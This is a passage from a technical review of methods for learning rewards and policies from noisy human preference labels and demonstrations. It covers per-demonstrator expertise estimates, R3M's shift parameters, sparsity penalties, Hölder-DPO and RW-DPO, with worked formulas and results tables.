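| +4 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| −1 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| −4 | 0.22 | 0.44 |

A bad label again shifts the weight more under the Laplace prior. But even a label that fits the reward perfectly gets an average weight of only 0.68, because one binary choice can barely raise the estimate above its prior value. Evidence accumulates quickly when several choices share a weight. Two labels at margin −4 favour α = 0 by a factor of about 770, and a taxi trajectory contains many turns. In their grid-world experiments, Zheng and colleagues estimate one weight per trajectory, which is therefore closer to estimating one weight per annotator than one per comparison.

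### Estimating the expertise of each demonstrator

Later methods mostly pool the evidence from each person's demonstrations. In *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022) learn a policy directly, without inferring a reward. For discrete actions, they assume that a demonstrator acts optimally with probability ρ and otherwise picks an action at random. With two options, this is the likelihood from the previous section with a separate error rate, (1 − ρ)/2, for each demonstrator. The rate can also vary by state, since the model can learn which skills each state requires and how much of each skill a demonstrator has.

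They tested the method on a task in which a robot arm puts a square nut on a rod, using demonstrations from six people of varying ability. Over seven subsets of the data, the learned policies scored an average of 66.4, against 61.6 for a strong imitation method that treats all demonstrators alike. The two methods tied at 78.0 on the full dataset, so the gains came from the smaller subsets. In chess endgames, they sorted players into five groups by rating and hid the ratings from the model. The estimated expertise followed the correct order but ranged only from 0.921 for the weakest group to 0.933 for the strongest.

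Letting expertise vary by situation did not improve results in these tests, but it did in a simulation with three demonstrators, each an expert at one of three tasks and almost entirely random at the other two. The learned policy scored 0.70, while the best demonstrator scored 0.44. When all three were experts at everything, the policy scored 0.89 and they scored 0.94, so estimating expertise slightly lowered performance on clean data. Beliaev and colleagues also explain that the estimates can be wrong in principle because the demonstrations may fit one optimal policy with mediocre demonstrators exactly as well as a different policy with better ones. They prove that their method can recover the right policy if the skills needed in each state are known and overlap enough between states.

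Random errors are easier to handle than consistent biases. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev and Pedarsani, 2024) gives each demonstrator both an inverse temperature and a bias, which is a personal deviation from the shared reward. The inverse temperature scales each demonstrator's contribution to the gradient of the shared reward, so erratic demonstrators have less influence. In grid worlds with five simulated demonstrators, this improved on ordinary maximum-entropy IRL by 30.3% on average over 121 combinations of noise and bias. The improvement was largest for consistent but biased demonstrators, to whom a temperature alone would wrongly give high weight. However, the model could set the shared reward to zero and explain everyone's behaviour by personal deviations. A penalty on the deviations discourages this, but Beliaev and Pedarsani offer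 no guarantee that the method recovers a better reward than standard IRL.

*Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) combines a reliability for each demonstrator with a score for each action. The method assumes that all demonstrators mix the same two policies, one optimal and one not, in different proportions. Pan and colleagues train a classifier to predict which demonstrator produced an action, and use the differences between demonstrators to infer which actions came from the same policy. In simulated robot tasks with six demonstrators whose share of optimal actions ranged from 0.1 to 0.9, the errors in the estimated shares stayed below 0.004. When the shares ranged only from 0.05 to 0.15, the errors were between 0.03 and 0.13, about as large as the shares themselves. A later stage of training corrected most of the mislabelled actions, but Pan and colleagues set one of its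 parameters to the true average share of optimal actions, which a real user wouldn't know.

Their model also cannot tell which of its two groups of actions is the good one, however many unlabelled demonstrations it has, so its estimates can come out exactly inverted. An expert therefore checks the estimates for a few actions and reverses every estimate if most of those checked are wrong. Five checks were enough in the main experiments, and a single check did about as well.

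Weighting people by overall quality fails when everyone is equally good but in different areas. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, simulated a grid with 20 shortcuts and demonstrators who each knew only one. They compared maximum-entropy IRL with a method that keeps only rewards under which every demonstrator comes within a stated distance of optimal. They scored each learned reward by how far truly optimal behaviour fell short of the best possible under that reward, so zero is perfect. Going from one demonstrator to all 20 barely improved maximum-entropy IRL's score, from 0.564 to 0.550, but improved the other method's from 0.389 to 0.043.

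Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on arithmetic demonstrations from five simulated people who could each use one tool. The maximum-entropy version preferred the correct answer to a nearly correct one only 32% of the time, compared with 70% for their method. The grid experiment fixed every demonstrator's inverse temperature at 1, so it doesn't test how well one could estimate that temperature. But the demonstrators there were about equally good overall, and equal weights would have been roughly right. The maximum-entropy method went wrong because it gives high reward to whatever people do most often, and most of them missed any given shortcut.

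## Adding a sparse shift to each comparison

One can add a number to a margin instead of multiplying it by a reliability weight. A label that contradicts the rewards then becomes probable without changing the rewards. Tibshirani (2013) tried this for ordinary classification in *Robust Logistic Regression using Shift Parameters*, and Tibshirani and Manning (2014) published a shorter account under the same title. Ten years later, Bukharin and colleagues applied the idea to reward models and DPO under the name R3M, for Robust Reward Modeling for RLHF.

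### Shifts in logistic regression

Logistic regression uses σ(s), where the score s is a weighted sum of an example's features. Tibshirani replaced this with σ(s + δ), giving each training example its own shift δ, and subtracted a penalty λ|δ| from the log-likelihood for each one. The penalty keeps most shifts at exactly zero. Without it, the shifts alone could fit every training label. After training, the model drops the shifts and classifies new examples by s alone.

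Existing software for penalised regression can fit this model, because adding a shift for one example is the same as adding a feature that equals 1 for that example and 0 for all the others. The problem also stays convex, so any local optimum is a global one.

Tibshirani's main test was to decide whether a word named a person. Five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, had labelled Wikipedia articles under few quality controls. She trained on the labels of one worker, who disagreed with the majority about as often as the average worker and had missed 7.5% of the names the majority marked. She tested on news articles that university researchers had annotated. Adding shifts raised recall, the share of names found, from 85.87% to 90.47%. Precision, the share of marked words that were names, stayed at 77%. The F1 score, which combines the two, rose from 81.19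 to 83.22.

A rival model by Bootkrajang and Kabán, which estimates one flipping probability for each class, scored 81.17, no better than plain logistic regression. Both of its probabilities fell to zero during training. Tibshirani attributes this to the data having far more features than examples, which made it easier to fit a wrong label by adjusting a few feature weights than by changing a probability that affects every example. A large reward network can also fit wrong labels by adjusting its weights, so an error rate fitted alongside one might shrink to zero as well.

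The gain was smaller, from 77.12 to 78.06, when the training labels came from a rule-based program that missed 37% of the names. Tibshirani suggests that such programs repeat the same mistake on similar words, so the wrong labels reinforce one another. Choosing λ was also harder here. Her first attempt gave a value so large that nearly every shift was zero, so she restricted the search to values that flagged about 4% of the examples, the known error rate.

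In simulations with random errors, shifts did much worse than the flipping model. With 30% of the negative examples mislabelled, accuracy was 79.55% for plain logistic regression, 81.11% with shifts and 87.14% with flipping probabilities. When every example within a narrow range of one feature was mislabelled instead, shifts were slightly more accurate than flipping probabilities, at 91.65% against 91.15%.

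### R3M's model and update

R3M adds the shift to the margin of a comparison, so that

P(reported label) = σ(m + δ)

and each comparison contributes

loss = −log σ(m + δ) + λ|δ|

with λ between 0 and 1. (As printed, the objective averages the first term over the n comparisons but sums the second, which would make each charge n times larger. The update rule in the same paper uses the version above.) The charge is the negative logarithm of a Laplace prior, the family that Zheng and colleagues chose for γ. They averaged over the possible values of γ, whereas R3M takes the single best value of each shift, which is why many shifts are exactly zero. Bukharin and colleagues let the nonzero shifts be arbitrary, and prove a recovery guarantee for datasets in which wrong labels become a vanishing share as the data grow.

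For a fixed reward model, the best shift has a simple formula. A negative shift would make the label less probable and still incur a charge, so the best shift is never negative. For a positive shift, the derivative of the loss with respect to δ is λ − (1 − σ(m + δ)). Setting this to zero gives σ(m + δ) = 1 − λ, or m + δ = log(1/λ − 1). If the margin already exceeds that value, no positive shift is worth its cost. Therefore

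shift = max(log(1/λ − 1) − m, 0)

For each batch of comparisons, the algorithm computes the margins with the current reward model, sets the shifts by the formula, and takes one gradient step on the network while holding the shifts fixed. It recomputes a comparison's shift each time the comparison comes up, so it doesn't need to store the shifts, and the formula adds almost no computation. In the DPO version, m is the DPO margin and everything else stays the same.

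### The shift as a cap on the gradient weight

Write t for the threshold log(1/λ − 1). Substituting the best shift back into the loss leaves a function of the margin alone:

loss = −log σ(m) when m ≥ t

loss = −log(1 − λ) + λ(t − m) when m < t

Below t the loss is a straight line with slope −λ, so the gradient weight is

weight = min(1 − σ(m), λ)

R3M is therefore ordinary logistic training with a cap on the gradient weight, and applying the cap directly gives exactly the same updates without computing any shifts. Statisticians already knew of similar equivalences. *Regularization of Case-Specific Parameters for Robustness and Efficiency* (Lee, MacEachern and Jung, 2012) describes how penalised shifts change the effective loss in many kinds of regression and classification.

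At λ = 0.2 the threshold is 1.39, and three labels with different margins fare as follows.

| Margin | Shift | Ordinary weight | R3M weight | Ordinary loss | R3M loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| +0.5 | 0.89 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| −3 | 4.39 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 3.05 | 1.10 |

The label at −3 has eight times the influence of the one at +2 under ordinary training, but only 1.7 times under R3M. The weight of the label at −3 stays at 0.20 however far its margin falls, so R3M never discards or reverses a label. Under the shared-rate likelihood, the weight falls towards zero.

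The label at +0.5 gets a nonzero shift even though it agrees with the reward model. R3M shifts every label whose probability under the model is below 1 − λ, which is 80% here. At λ = 0.01, the value Tibshirani used for the program's labels, it shifts every label below 99%. A nonzero shift therefore doesn't mean that the label is probably wrong.

Raising λ above 0.5 moves the threshold below zero, so R3M flags only labels that conflict with the model's prediction. The threshold is −1.10 at λ = 0.75 and −1.73 at λ = 0.85. But λ also caps the weight of each flagged label. At λ = 0.85, a label at margin −4 keeps a weight of 0.85, compared with 0.98 under ordinary training. Because λ controls both the threshold and the cap, a user can't flag few labels and also down-weight them strongly.

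The cap also changes the size of the fitted rewards. Suppose again that many comparisons are alike and that a share p of their labels, more than half, favour the better output. Once the opposing labels reach the cap, the two sides balance at

fitted difference = log(p / ((1 − p)λ) − 1)

| True difference | Error rate | Plain loss | R3M, λ = 0.2 | R3M, λ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0% | 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.2 |
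| 2 | 0% | 2.0 | 3.6 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 0% | 4.0 | 5.6 | 4.2 |
| 2 | 10% | 1.4 | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 10% | 2.0 | 3.6 | 2.2 |

A low λ exaggerates differences, especially small ones. At λ = 0.2, even a bare majority produces a fitted difference of at least 1.39, so near-ties look like clear preferences. The effect resembles that of a support vector machine, a classifier that tries to keep every example at least a set distance from the boundary, and Tibshirani notes that her shifts play the role of its slack variables. A high λ leaves small differences alone but barely repairs the shrinkage that flipped labels cause, recovering only 0.1 of the lost 2.0 in the last row.

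Luo and colleagues tested the same absolute-value penalty in simulations with a linear reward, choosing λ by its fit to clean validation labels. When labels were flipped only on comparisons with a true reward difference of at least 3.5, the method flagged 99% of the flipped labels. It also flagged 35% of the correct labels, so only 19% of its flags were right. A flag only caps a comparison's weight, so the wrong flags did limited harm. The estimated reward direction was 0.121 radians from the true one, compared with 0.150 for the plain loss and 0.093 for the shared-rate likelihood.

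On clean data, the shifts did more harm to the estimated size of the reward. With no flips, the relative error was 0.466 with shifts and 0.162 without. With 20% random flips, the shifts reduced the error from 0.563 to 0.302. Exaggerated differences would explain the poor result on clean labels, though Luo and colleagues also point out that an absolute-value penalty biases the estimates because it continues to penalize large shifts.

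Capping each label's weight doesn't fully limit a wrong label's effect on the network, which also depends on how much the two outputs differ. Take a reward equal to θ times a single feature, where θ should be positive. In each of ten correct comparisons, the winner has one more unit of the feature than the loser. In one flipped comparison, the reported winner has 20 fewer units. Starting from θ = 0 with λ = 0.2, every label has a weight of 0.2. The correct labels push θ up with a total strength of 2, and the flipped one pushes it down with a strength of 4. Training settles at θ = −0.11 and ranks all ten correct comparisons the wrong way round, as does training with the plain loss.

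Menon (2020), in *Can gradient clipping mitigate label noise?*, examined this kind of cap, which turns the logistic loss into a Huberised loss. Mizrahi, Yüksel and Marlen Kyzy (2021), in a replication of that work, summarise its claim that Huberised losses fail under some patterns of label noise that "partially Huberised" losses can handle. *Optimized Gradient Clipping for Noisy Label Learning* (2024) explains that partially Huberised losses cap the slope of the loss with respect to the predicted probability instead of the score. With that slope capped at 5, the gradient weight is 0.23 at margin −3 and 0.01 at −6. In the example above, the flipped label would have little effect once θ was well above zero. However, the partially Huberised loss is not convex, so training that starts at θ = 0 may never reach that region.

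### Tests on simulated robots

Bukharin and colleagues first tried R3M on three simulated robots, HalfCheetah, Ant and Hopper, in the PyBullet physics simulator. The reward model was a small network with two hidden layers of 64 units. They generated labels from the simulator's true reward and corrupted them in three ways:

- Stochastic noise drew each label from the Bradley–Terry model at a temperature of 1, 2 or 3, so most errors fell on close comparisons.
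- Myopic noise came from an annotator who gave more weight to the end of each clip than to the beginning.
- Irrational noise flipped the comparisons with the largest true differences. In batches of 64, this meant 4, 8 or 16 flipped labels, or up to 25%.

Each type had three strengths, which made 27 settings across three robots. The researchers trained policies for two million time steps with ten random seeds and measured the policies' return as a fraction of the return from a policy trained on the true reward.

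| Robot and noise | Plain loss | R3M |
|---|---|---|
| Ant, stochastic, temperature 2 | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| Hopper, stochastic, temperature 2 | 0.41 | 0.65 |
| HalfCheetah, myopic, strongest | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| HalfCheetah, irrational, 6% flipped | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| HalfCheetah, irrational, 25% flipped | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| Ant, irrational, 25% flipped | 0.21 | 0.26 |

R3M had the higher average in 26 of 27 settings, all except HalfCheetah with 6% irrational flips. Many of the gaps were small compared with the variation between seeds, but their direction was consistent. With a quarter of the labels flipped on the clearest comparisons, neither method learned much.

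The tuning favoured R3M. Bukharin and colleagues tuned the learning rate and number of epochs for both methods, but for R3M they also tried nine values of λ, from 0.1 to 0.9, in each setting. They therefore tried nine times as many configurations for R3M, and they chose the best by the return of the resulting policy, which is also what they reported. Picking the best of a larger number of noisy results raises the expected score even if λ has no effect.

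The chosen values of λ were below 0.5 in 15 of the 27 settings and as low as 0.1 in seven. An untrained reward model has margins near zero, so at λ = 0.1 R3M flags nearly every label at the start of training. A sparse set of corrections therefore can't explain the improvement in those runs, at least early in training. A more likely reason is that the cap kept strongly contradicted labels from dominating the gradient. In one setting of each noise type, Bukharin and colleagues found that wrong labels were much more common among comparisons with a positive shift than among the rest. But R3M gives positive shifts to the labels with the lowest margins, so any reward model that had learned something useful would show a similar difference.

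### Tests on dialogue and summarization

In the language experiments, Bukharin and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 7B, an open model from Meta, with DPO and with R3M's version of DPO. They used dialogue data from HH-RLHF and human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. They left the labels unchanged to see whether popular datasets already contain enough errors for a robust method to help.

Claude 3 Sonnet compared each trained model's responses with those of the model before preference training, on 800 prompts per task. It judged every pair in both orders, and a response counted as the winner only if it won both times. Bukharin and colleagues also report a score based on wins minus losses, from which one can work out the loss rates.

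| Method | Dialogue: wins | Dialogue: losses | Summarization: wins | Summarization: losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 59.88% | 11.2% | 57.71% | 9.0% |
| DPO with R3M | 64.13% | 11.5% | 62.13% | 11.1% |
| DPO with dropout | 61.88% | 15.0% | 53.88% | 12.3% |
| SLiC-HF | 62.25% | 11.5% | 58.38% | 10.9% |
| Data filtering | 55.13% | 20.2% | 62.63% | 10.5% |

Dropout randomly switches off parts of the network during training. SLiC-HF is another way to train on preferences. Data filtering trains one DPO model on all the comparisons, discards those whose margin falls below a threshold, and trains a second model on the rest. It did slightly better than R3M on summarization but required twice as much training, and it did worse than plain DPO on dialogue.

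R3M's win rate was more than four points higher than DPO's on both tasks. On summarization its loss rate was also about two points higher, so its lead in wins minus losses was only 2.3 points. With 800 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 1.7 points. If the judgements are independent, both gaps in win rate are a little under two standard errors of the difference. The methods shared the same prompts, so the true uncertainty may be smaller. The results are encouraging but not conclusive evidence that R3M is better.

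R3M again had one more setting to tune. Bukharin and colleagues tried λ = 0.65, 0.75 and 0.85 for summarization and 0.75, 0.8 and 0.85 for dialogue, and report that values near the chosen ones also beat DPO. All of these values are above 0.5, so R3M flagged only labels with clearly negative margins and reduced their weights slightly.

R3M flagged 1.2% of the dialogue comparisons and 10.8% of the summarization comparisons. At λ = 0.75 or more, the cap removes at most a quarter of a flagged label's gradient. Such a modest change to so few dialogue comparisons seems unlikely to have added four points to the win rate by itself. Differences in the other tuned settings, or chance, may account for part of the gain.

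Bukharin and colleagues conclude that both datasets contain noisy preferences and that the summarization data may have more. The flagged shares are weak evidence for this because they depend on λ and on the scale of the margins, which in DPO varies with β and the length of training. Ordinary disagreement also produces flags. If every comparison had a true difference of 2 and no label was flipped, 12% of the labels would still have a margin of −2 under the Bradley–Terry model, and R3M would flag all of those labels even at λ = 0.85.

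As a separate check, they asked Claude 3 whether it agreed with the human labels on a subset of the training data. It agreed less often with the flagged labels than with the others, which suggests that the flags are informative. GPT-4's low agreement with low-margin labels suggested the same about margins in Wang and colleagues' study. Neither check can distinguish errors from close calls, because a second judge would disagree more often with the human labels in both cases.

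Deliberately flipping labels is a more direct test, because the experimenter knows the added errors are errors. Bukharin and colleagues randomly flipped training labels at several rates, and R3M scored higher than DPO at every rate on both tasks. On summarization, R3M's advantage was larger with the flips than without them.

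## Sparsity priors, and weights that can reverse a label

R3M caps the influence of a suspect label, but the shape of its penalty keeps that influence above zero, however strongly the reward model contradicts the label. Other penalty shapes can remove the influence of the worst labels entirely, and penalizing a reliability weight instead of a shift makes it possible to reverse those labels.

### From priors to penalties

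A prior states how large a correction is likely to be before anyone looks at the label. If f(δ) is the prior density of a comparison's shift δ, the most probable shift is the one that minimises

−log P(reported label given δ) − log f(δ)

The second term is the penalty. Apart from constants, a Gaussian prior with variance v gives δ²/(2v), and a Laplace prior gives λ|δ|.

The slope of the penalty is the rate at which it rises as a label is corrected further. For most labels to keep full trust, the slope must be positive even at zero correction, or every mild disagreement would produce a small correction. This corresponds to a prior with a sharp peak at full trust. For a badly wrong label to lose its influence, the slope must also fall as the correction grows, which corresponds to a heavy tail. A Gaussian prior meets neither condition, since the slope of its penalty starts at zero and keeps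 rising. A Laplace prior has the sharp peak, but the slope of its penalty is constant, so it fails the second condition.

Statisticians developed sparsity priors for regression coefficients, most of which they expected to be zero. *Lasso Meets Horseshoe* (2017) names a peak at the origin and heavy tails as the key features of a large family of these priors. *Sparsity by Default* (2026) explains that a single Laplace penalty cannot remove noise without also shrinking the true signals. *Locally adaptive smoothing with Markov random fields and shrinkage priors* (2015) places the Laplace prior between the Gaussian and the spike-and-slab prior. The spike-and-slab prior sets each quantity to exactly zero with some probability (the spike) and otherwise draws it from a broad distribution (the slab).

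The spike-and-slab prior needs a hidden yes-or-no variable for every quantity. *Bayesian inference in high-dimensional models* (2021) describes continuous alternatives, such as the popular horseshoe prior. The horseshoe's density is infinite at zero and falls roughly as 1/δ² in the tails, so the penalty grows like 2 log|δ| and the added penalty for further correction shrinks towards zero. It is less settled how heavy the tail must be. *Conditions for Posterior Contraction in the Sparse Normal Means Problem* (2015) reports an argument by Polson and Scott that any exponential tail on the variance of each quantity forces a trade-off between shrinking noise and preserving signal. The paper's own theorem allows exponential tails, provided the prior also puts enough probability near zero.

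The shared-rate likelihood is closely related to a spike-and-slab prior, because it gives each label two possible states, faithful or flipped. It averages over both states, whereas a penalised method picks the single best correction for each label.

### Small and large contradictions

The effect of each penalty is easiest to see in ordinary regression, where the residual r, the difference between an observation and its prediction, can be any size. A shift δ absorbs part of the residual, and the remainder, r − δ, is the observation's pull on the fit. The best shift minimises (r − δ)²/2 plus the penalty. The table gives the pull under four penalties. The Gaussian prior has variance 1, and the other three penalties set δ to zero for residuals up to 2.

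| Penalty | r = 1 | r = 3 | r = 5 | r = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian (squared) | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Laplace (absolute value) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Fixed charge for any shift | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Minimax-concave, a = 3 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The Gaussian penalty halves every residual, so good observations lose influence and terrible ones keep a lot. The absolute-value penalty leaves the good observation's residual unchanged and caps the others at 2. A spike-and-slab prior with a very broad slab reduces to a fixed penalty, the same for any nonzero shift, when one picks the likelier component. Each observation then has either full influence or none, and a tiny change in the fit can switch it from one to the other.

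The minimax-concave penalty (MCP) is a compromise between the last two. Zhang (2010), in *Nearly unbiased variable selection under minimax concave penalty*, introduced it for selecting regression variables. For a correction of size u it charges

ρ(u) = λu − u²/(2a) for u up to aλ, and aλ²/2 beyond that

The slope of the MCP starts at λ, like that of the absolute-value penalty, and falls linearly to zero at u = aλ. The MCP approaches the absolute-value penalty as a becomes very large, and a constant penalty on any nonzero u as a approaches zero. Any penalty whose slope falls to zero must curve downwards somewhere, which can create several local minima. Zhang chose this shape because it keeps the maximum curvature as small as possible.

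In regression, the best shift is never larger than the residual. With a preference label, a larger shift always makes the label more probable, so once the penalty is flat, the best shift is infinite and the label contributes no gradient. Under a fixed penalty K for any nonzero shift, training discards a label exactly when its loss exceeds K. *Sparsity information and regularization in the horseshoe and other shrinkage priors* (2017) notes a similar problem with the horseshoe prior in logistic regression, where the data may not limit the largest coefficients, and proposes a version that still shrinks them somewhat. Even an infinite shift only discards a label, so shifts can never reverse one.

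### Why the absolute-value penalty stays biased

She and Owen (2010), in *Outlier Detection Using Nonconvex Penalized Regression*, gave every observation in a regression its own shift and compared penalties on those shifts. They proved that the absolute-value penalty gives the same coefficients as Huber's older method, which caps each residual's influence. Every flagged observation still pulls on the fit with strength λ, and these pulls can add up. Outliers with unusual feature values are especially harmful because the same pull moves the coefficients further, as in the earlier example where one flipped comparison outweighed ten correct ones.

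Their clearest example is an artificial dataset of 75 observations in which the first ten are outliers and the next four are good observations with unusual features. The absolute-value penalty flagged the four good observations and none of the ten outliers. Changing λ didn't help, since the four good observations always received shifts and the outliers mostly did not. The outliers had pulled the fit towards themselves, so they looked normal (masking) and the good observations looked wrong (swamping). When She and Owen switched to the fixed penalty, the method flagged all ten outliers and no good observations.

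In She and Owen's simulations with 1,000 observations, 15 features and 200 outliers at an extreme position, a tuned version of the fixed-charge method missed 0.4% of the outliers and wrongly flagged 2.1% of the good observations. The best of four established robust methods missed 24% of the outliers. They warn, however, that their method generally needs a good robust fit to start from, and such a fit takes a lot of computation or is unreliable in high dimensions. The method's penalty is not convex, so a poor starting fit can lead it to a bad solution.

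Zhang found the same bias in variable selection. In a simulation with 200 candidate variables, of which 20 mattered, the absolute-value penalty at its best strength selected exactly those 20 in 44% of runs, and the MCP did so in 97%.

These results apply only partly to preference data. A regression residual of 10 is strong evidence by itself, but a preference label has only two possible values, so the size of the contradiction comes entirely from the model. The consequences of a mistake also differ. She and Owen consider masking much worse than swamping, because losing a few good observations only makes the estimates less precise. If a method reverses labels, swamping is worse than losing data because it adds wrong labels.

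### Ignoring strong contradictions without a latent weight

A loss function can also have this effect on its own. Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, replaced the DPO loss with one they call Hölder-DPO. Let p = σ(m) be the probability the model gives a label, and let k be a positive constant. Each label contributes

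loss = −(1 + k) pᵏ + k pᵏ⁺¹

Differentiating with respect to the margin gives a gradient weight of k(1 + k) pᵏ (1 − p)². At the default of k = 2, this weight is 0.375 at a margin of 0, 0.066 at −2 and 0.002 at −4. The ordinary DPO weight at −4 is 0.98. Statisticians call a method redescending if an observation's influence returns to zero as the observation becomes more extreme.

Fujisawa and colleagues prove that DPO and four variants of it, including cDPO and rDPO, are not redescending, and describe their own method, Hölder-DPO, as the first that is. Their list leaves out the shared-rate likelihood, whose weight also tends to zero at large negative margins, so Copas's 1988 model already had this property. Neither method can reverse a label, but Hölder-DPO discounts contradictions more steeply, since the shared-rate weight at a margin of −4 is still 0.12 with e = 0.1.

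Hölder-DPO also gives an estimate of the share of flipped labels without any clean data. After training, one computes

estimated flip share = 1 − mean(p) · mean(pᵏ) / mean(pᵏ⁺¹)

If the model gives every correct label a probability of 1 and every flipped label a probability of 0, this estimate equals the true share of flipped labels. The method then flags the estimated share of the dataset, starting with the labels that have the lowest probability.

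To test it, Fujisawa and colleagues took 10,000 comparisons of movie-review continuations, excluding pairs that a sentiment model scored almost equally. They flipped up to 40% of the labels and trained GPT2-large on the result. The estimates of the flipped share were accurate up to 20% and too low beyond that. With 40% flipped, k = 2 gave an estimate of 24%, and 93% of the flagged labels really were flipped. Raising k to 6 brought the estimate to 41%, but only 83% of the flagged labels were then correct flags. A user who doesn't know the true share can't tell which k gives the more accurate estimate.

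For the original labels in HH-RLHF, the estimate was about 25%. This probably includes a good deal of ordinary disagreement, which R3M also flags. If every comparison had a true reward difference of 2, no label were flipped and the model's probabilities were exactly right, the formula with k = 2 would still give 10%. Fujisawa and colleagues' inspection of the flagged comparisons also suggests ordinary disagreement, because in many of them the prompt called for a refusal and both responses supplied the harmful information.

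Removing the flagged comparisons nevertheless improved the GPT-4 win rate of every method tested. Plain DPO on the cleaned data did better than Hölder-DPO on the original data. So the flags were useful for training, even if many of them marked ambiguous comparisons rather than mistakes.

### A weight that runs from trust to reversal

Luo and colleagues combined the MCP with a weight that can reverse a label. Their method, RW-DPO (October 2026), gives each comparison a reliability weight w between 0 and 1:

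P(reported label) = w σ(m) + (1 − w)(1 − σ(m))

This is the shared-rate likelihood with a separate error rate, 1 − w, for every label. It becomes simpler in terms of the agreement g = 2σ(m) − 1, which runs from −1, when the model is certain the label is wrong, to +1, when it is certain the label is right:

P(reported label) = 1/2 + (w − 1/2) g

As before, w = 1 is full trust and w = 0 is reversal. The gradient weight is

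(2w − 1) σ(m)(1 − σ(m)) / P(reported label)

and it is negative when w is below one half, so the label then pushes the model the other way.

Without a penalty, the best choice would be to reverse every label that the model contradicts. RW-DPO prevents this by applying the MCP to u = −log w. Full trust (w = 1) corresponds to u = 0, w = 1/2 to u = 0.69, and reversal (w = 0) to u = ∞.

On this scale, the heavy tail makes reversal possible. An absolute-value penalty would equal −λ log w, which is infinite at w = 0. For a single label, the weight could then never fall below λ/(1 + λ), or 0.63 at the setting used in the example below. The MCP levels off at aλ²/2, so the penalty for reversing a label is finite.

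As with negative values of α, reversing every ranking and every label leaves the likelihood unchanged. The penalty favours the solution that leaves most labels unreversed, and RW-DPO starts from an ordinary DPO fit with every w = 1 to avoid the other solution. This relies on the first fit ranking most comparisons correctly.

### The update, with two labels as examples

RW-DPO alternates between updating the weights and training the policy with those weights held fixed. To update the weights, it first divides the margins by a robust estimate of their standard deviation, 1.4826 times the median distance of the margins from their median. A few extreme margins barely affect this estimate. Margins grow during training, so without this rescaling a fixed penalty would flag more and more labels.

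*PLC-DPO* also standardises the margins, but subtracts their running average first. It then uses a fixed formula to divide each label's influence among three losses, for a correct label, a flipped label and a tie. Because of the subtraction, a label that the model mildly supports can count as evidence of a flip if its margin is below average. RW-DPO doesn't subtract anything, so only negative margins count against a label.

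The user sets two constants. The first is the cut c, the number of robust standard deviations by which the model must contradict a label before the weight drops below 1. The second is the saturation weight, below which further loss of trust costs nothing. They determine the penalty through

λ = eᶜ − 1 and a = −log(saturation weight)/λ

The formula for λ comes from comparing how the loss and the penalty change as w drops just below 1. The loss falls at a rate of e^|z| − 1, where z is the standardised margin, and the penalty rises at a rate of λ. Lowering w therefore reduces their sum only if |z| is greater than c.

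The exact best weight has no closed form because the penalty is curved. RW-DPO therefore replaces the penalty with its tangent at the current weight, which has slope

s = max(λ + log(w)/a, 0)

With g computed from the standardised margin, the new weight is 1 if g ≥ 0. If g is negative, it is

new w = min(1, s(1 + |g|) / (2|g|(1 + s)))

This is 0 when s = 0. As w falls, s also falls, so w can fall further on the next pass. Zheng and colleagues' Laplace prior for demonstrations creates similar feedback, but there the weight could only make an action uninformative.

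For example, c = 1 and a saturation weight of 0.3 give λ = 1.72 and a = 0.70. The table follows one label contradicted by 3 robust standard deviations and another by 1.5. It assumes a robust standard deviation of 1 and fixed margins, although in practice the margins change as the policy trains.

| Pass | w, contradicted by 3 | Gradient weight | w, contradicted by 1.5 | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
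| start | 1 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.04 | 0.81 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.01 | 0.76 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.44 | −0.01 | 0.72 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.37 | −0.02 | 0.72 | 0.18 |
| 6 | 0.24 | −0.03 | 0.71 | 0.17 |
| 7 | 0 | −0.05 | 0.71 | 0.17 |

The first label's weight drops below the saturation weight on the sixth pass, so the seventh pass sets it to zero. The second label's weight settles at 0.71. At these settings, labels contradicted by more than 1.87 robust standard deviations end up reversed, and those contradicted by between 1 and 1.87 keep an intermediate weight.

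Nearly all the change in the first label's influence comes on the first pass, when its gradient weight falls from 0.95 to 0.04. A weight of 0.67 means a one-in-three chance that the label is flipped, and with that chance, the model's strong disagreement makes a flip by far the more likely explanation. Fully reversing the label after that changes its influence little. Consistent with this, Luo and colleagues find that settings that permit reversal and settings that only down-weight are equivalent for estimating the reward when flips are clear-cut.

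Reversal also depends on the saturation weight. At c = 1, it must be above 0.224, or no label's weight can reach zero. With a saturation weight of 0.005, for example, even the most strongly contradicted label has a weight of 0.61.

The second label shows that the update does not always find the weight with the lowest penalised loss. The loss is 1.70 at w = 1, 1.51 at w = 0.71 and 1.24 at w = 0, but the update starts from full trust, moves downhill and stops at the first local minimum. An exact minimiser would reverse every label contradicted by more than about 1.04 robust standard deviations, because the penalty for a reversal is only 1.03 at these settings. That penalty would suit a belief that 26% of labels were flipped. The update's starting point and path therefore largely limit how many labels RW-DPO reverses at these settings, and a different optimiser could reverse many more with the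 same penalty.

### RW-DPO in simulations

Luo and colleagues tested RW-DPO on simulated comparisons with a linear reward, so they knew the true reward and which labels were flipped. They generated 2,000 or 8,000 comparisons with 10 or 50 features each and repeated every setting 100 times. Flips were either random or feature-dependent, meaning more common when a feature unrelated to the true preference was high. Because the features had skewed distributions, the feature-dependent flips biased the direction of the fitted reward.

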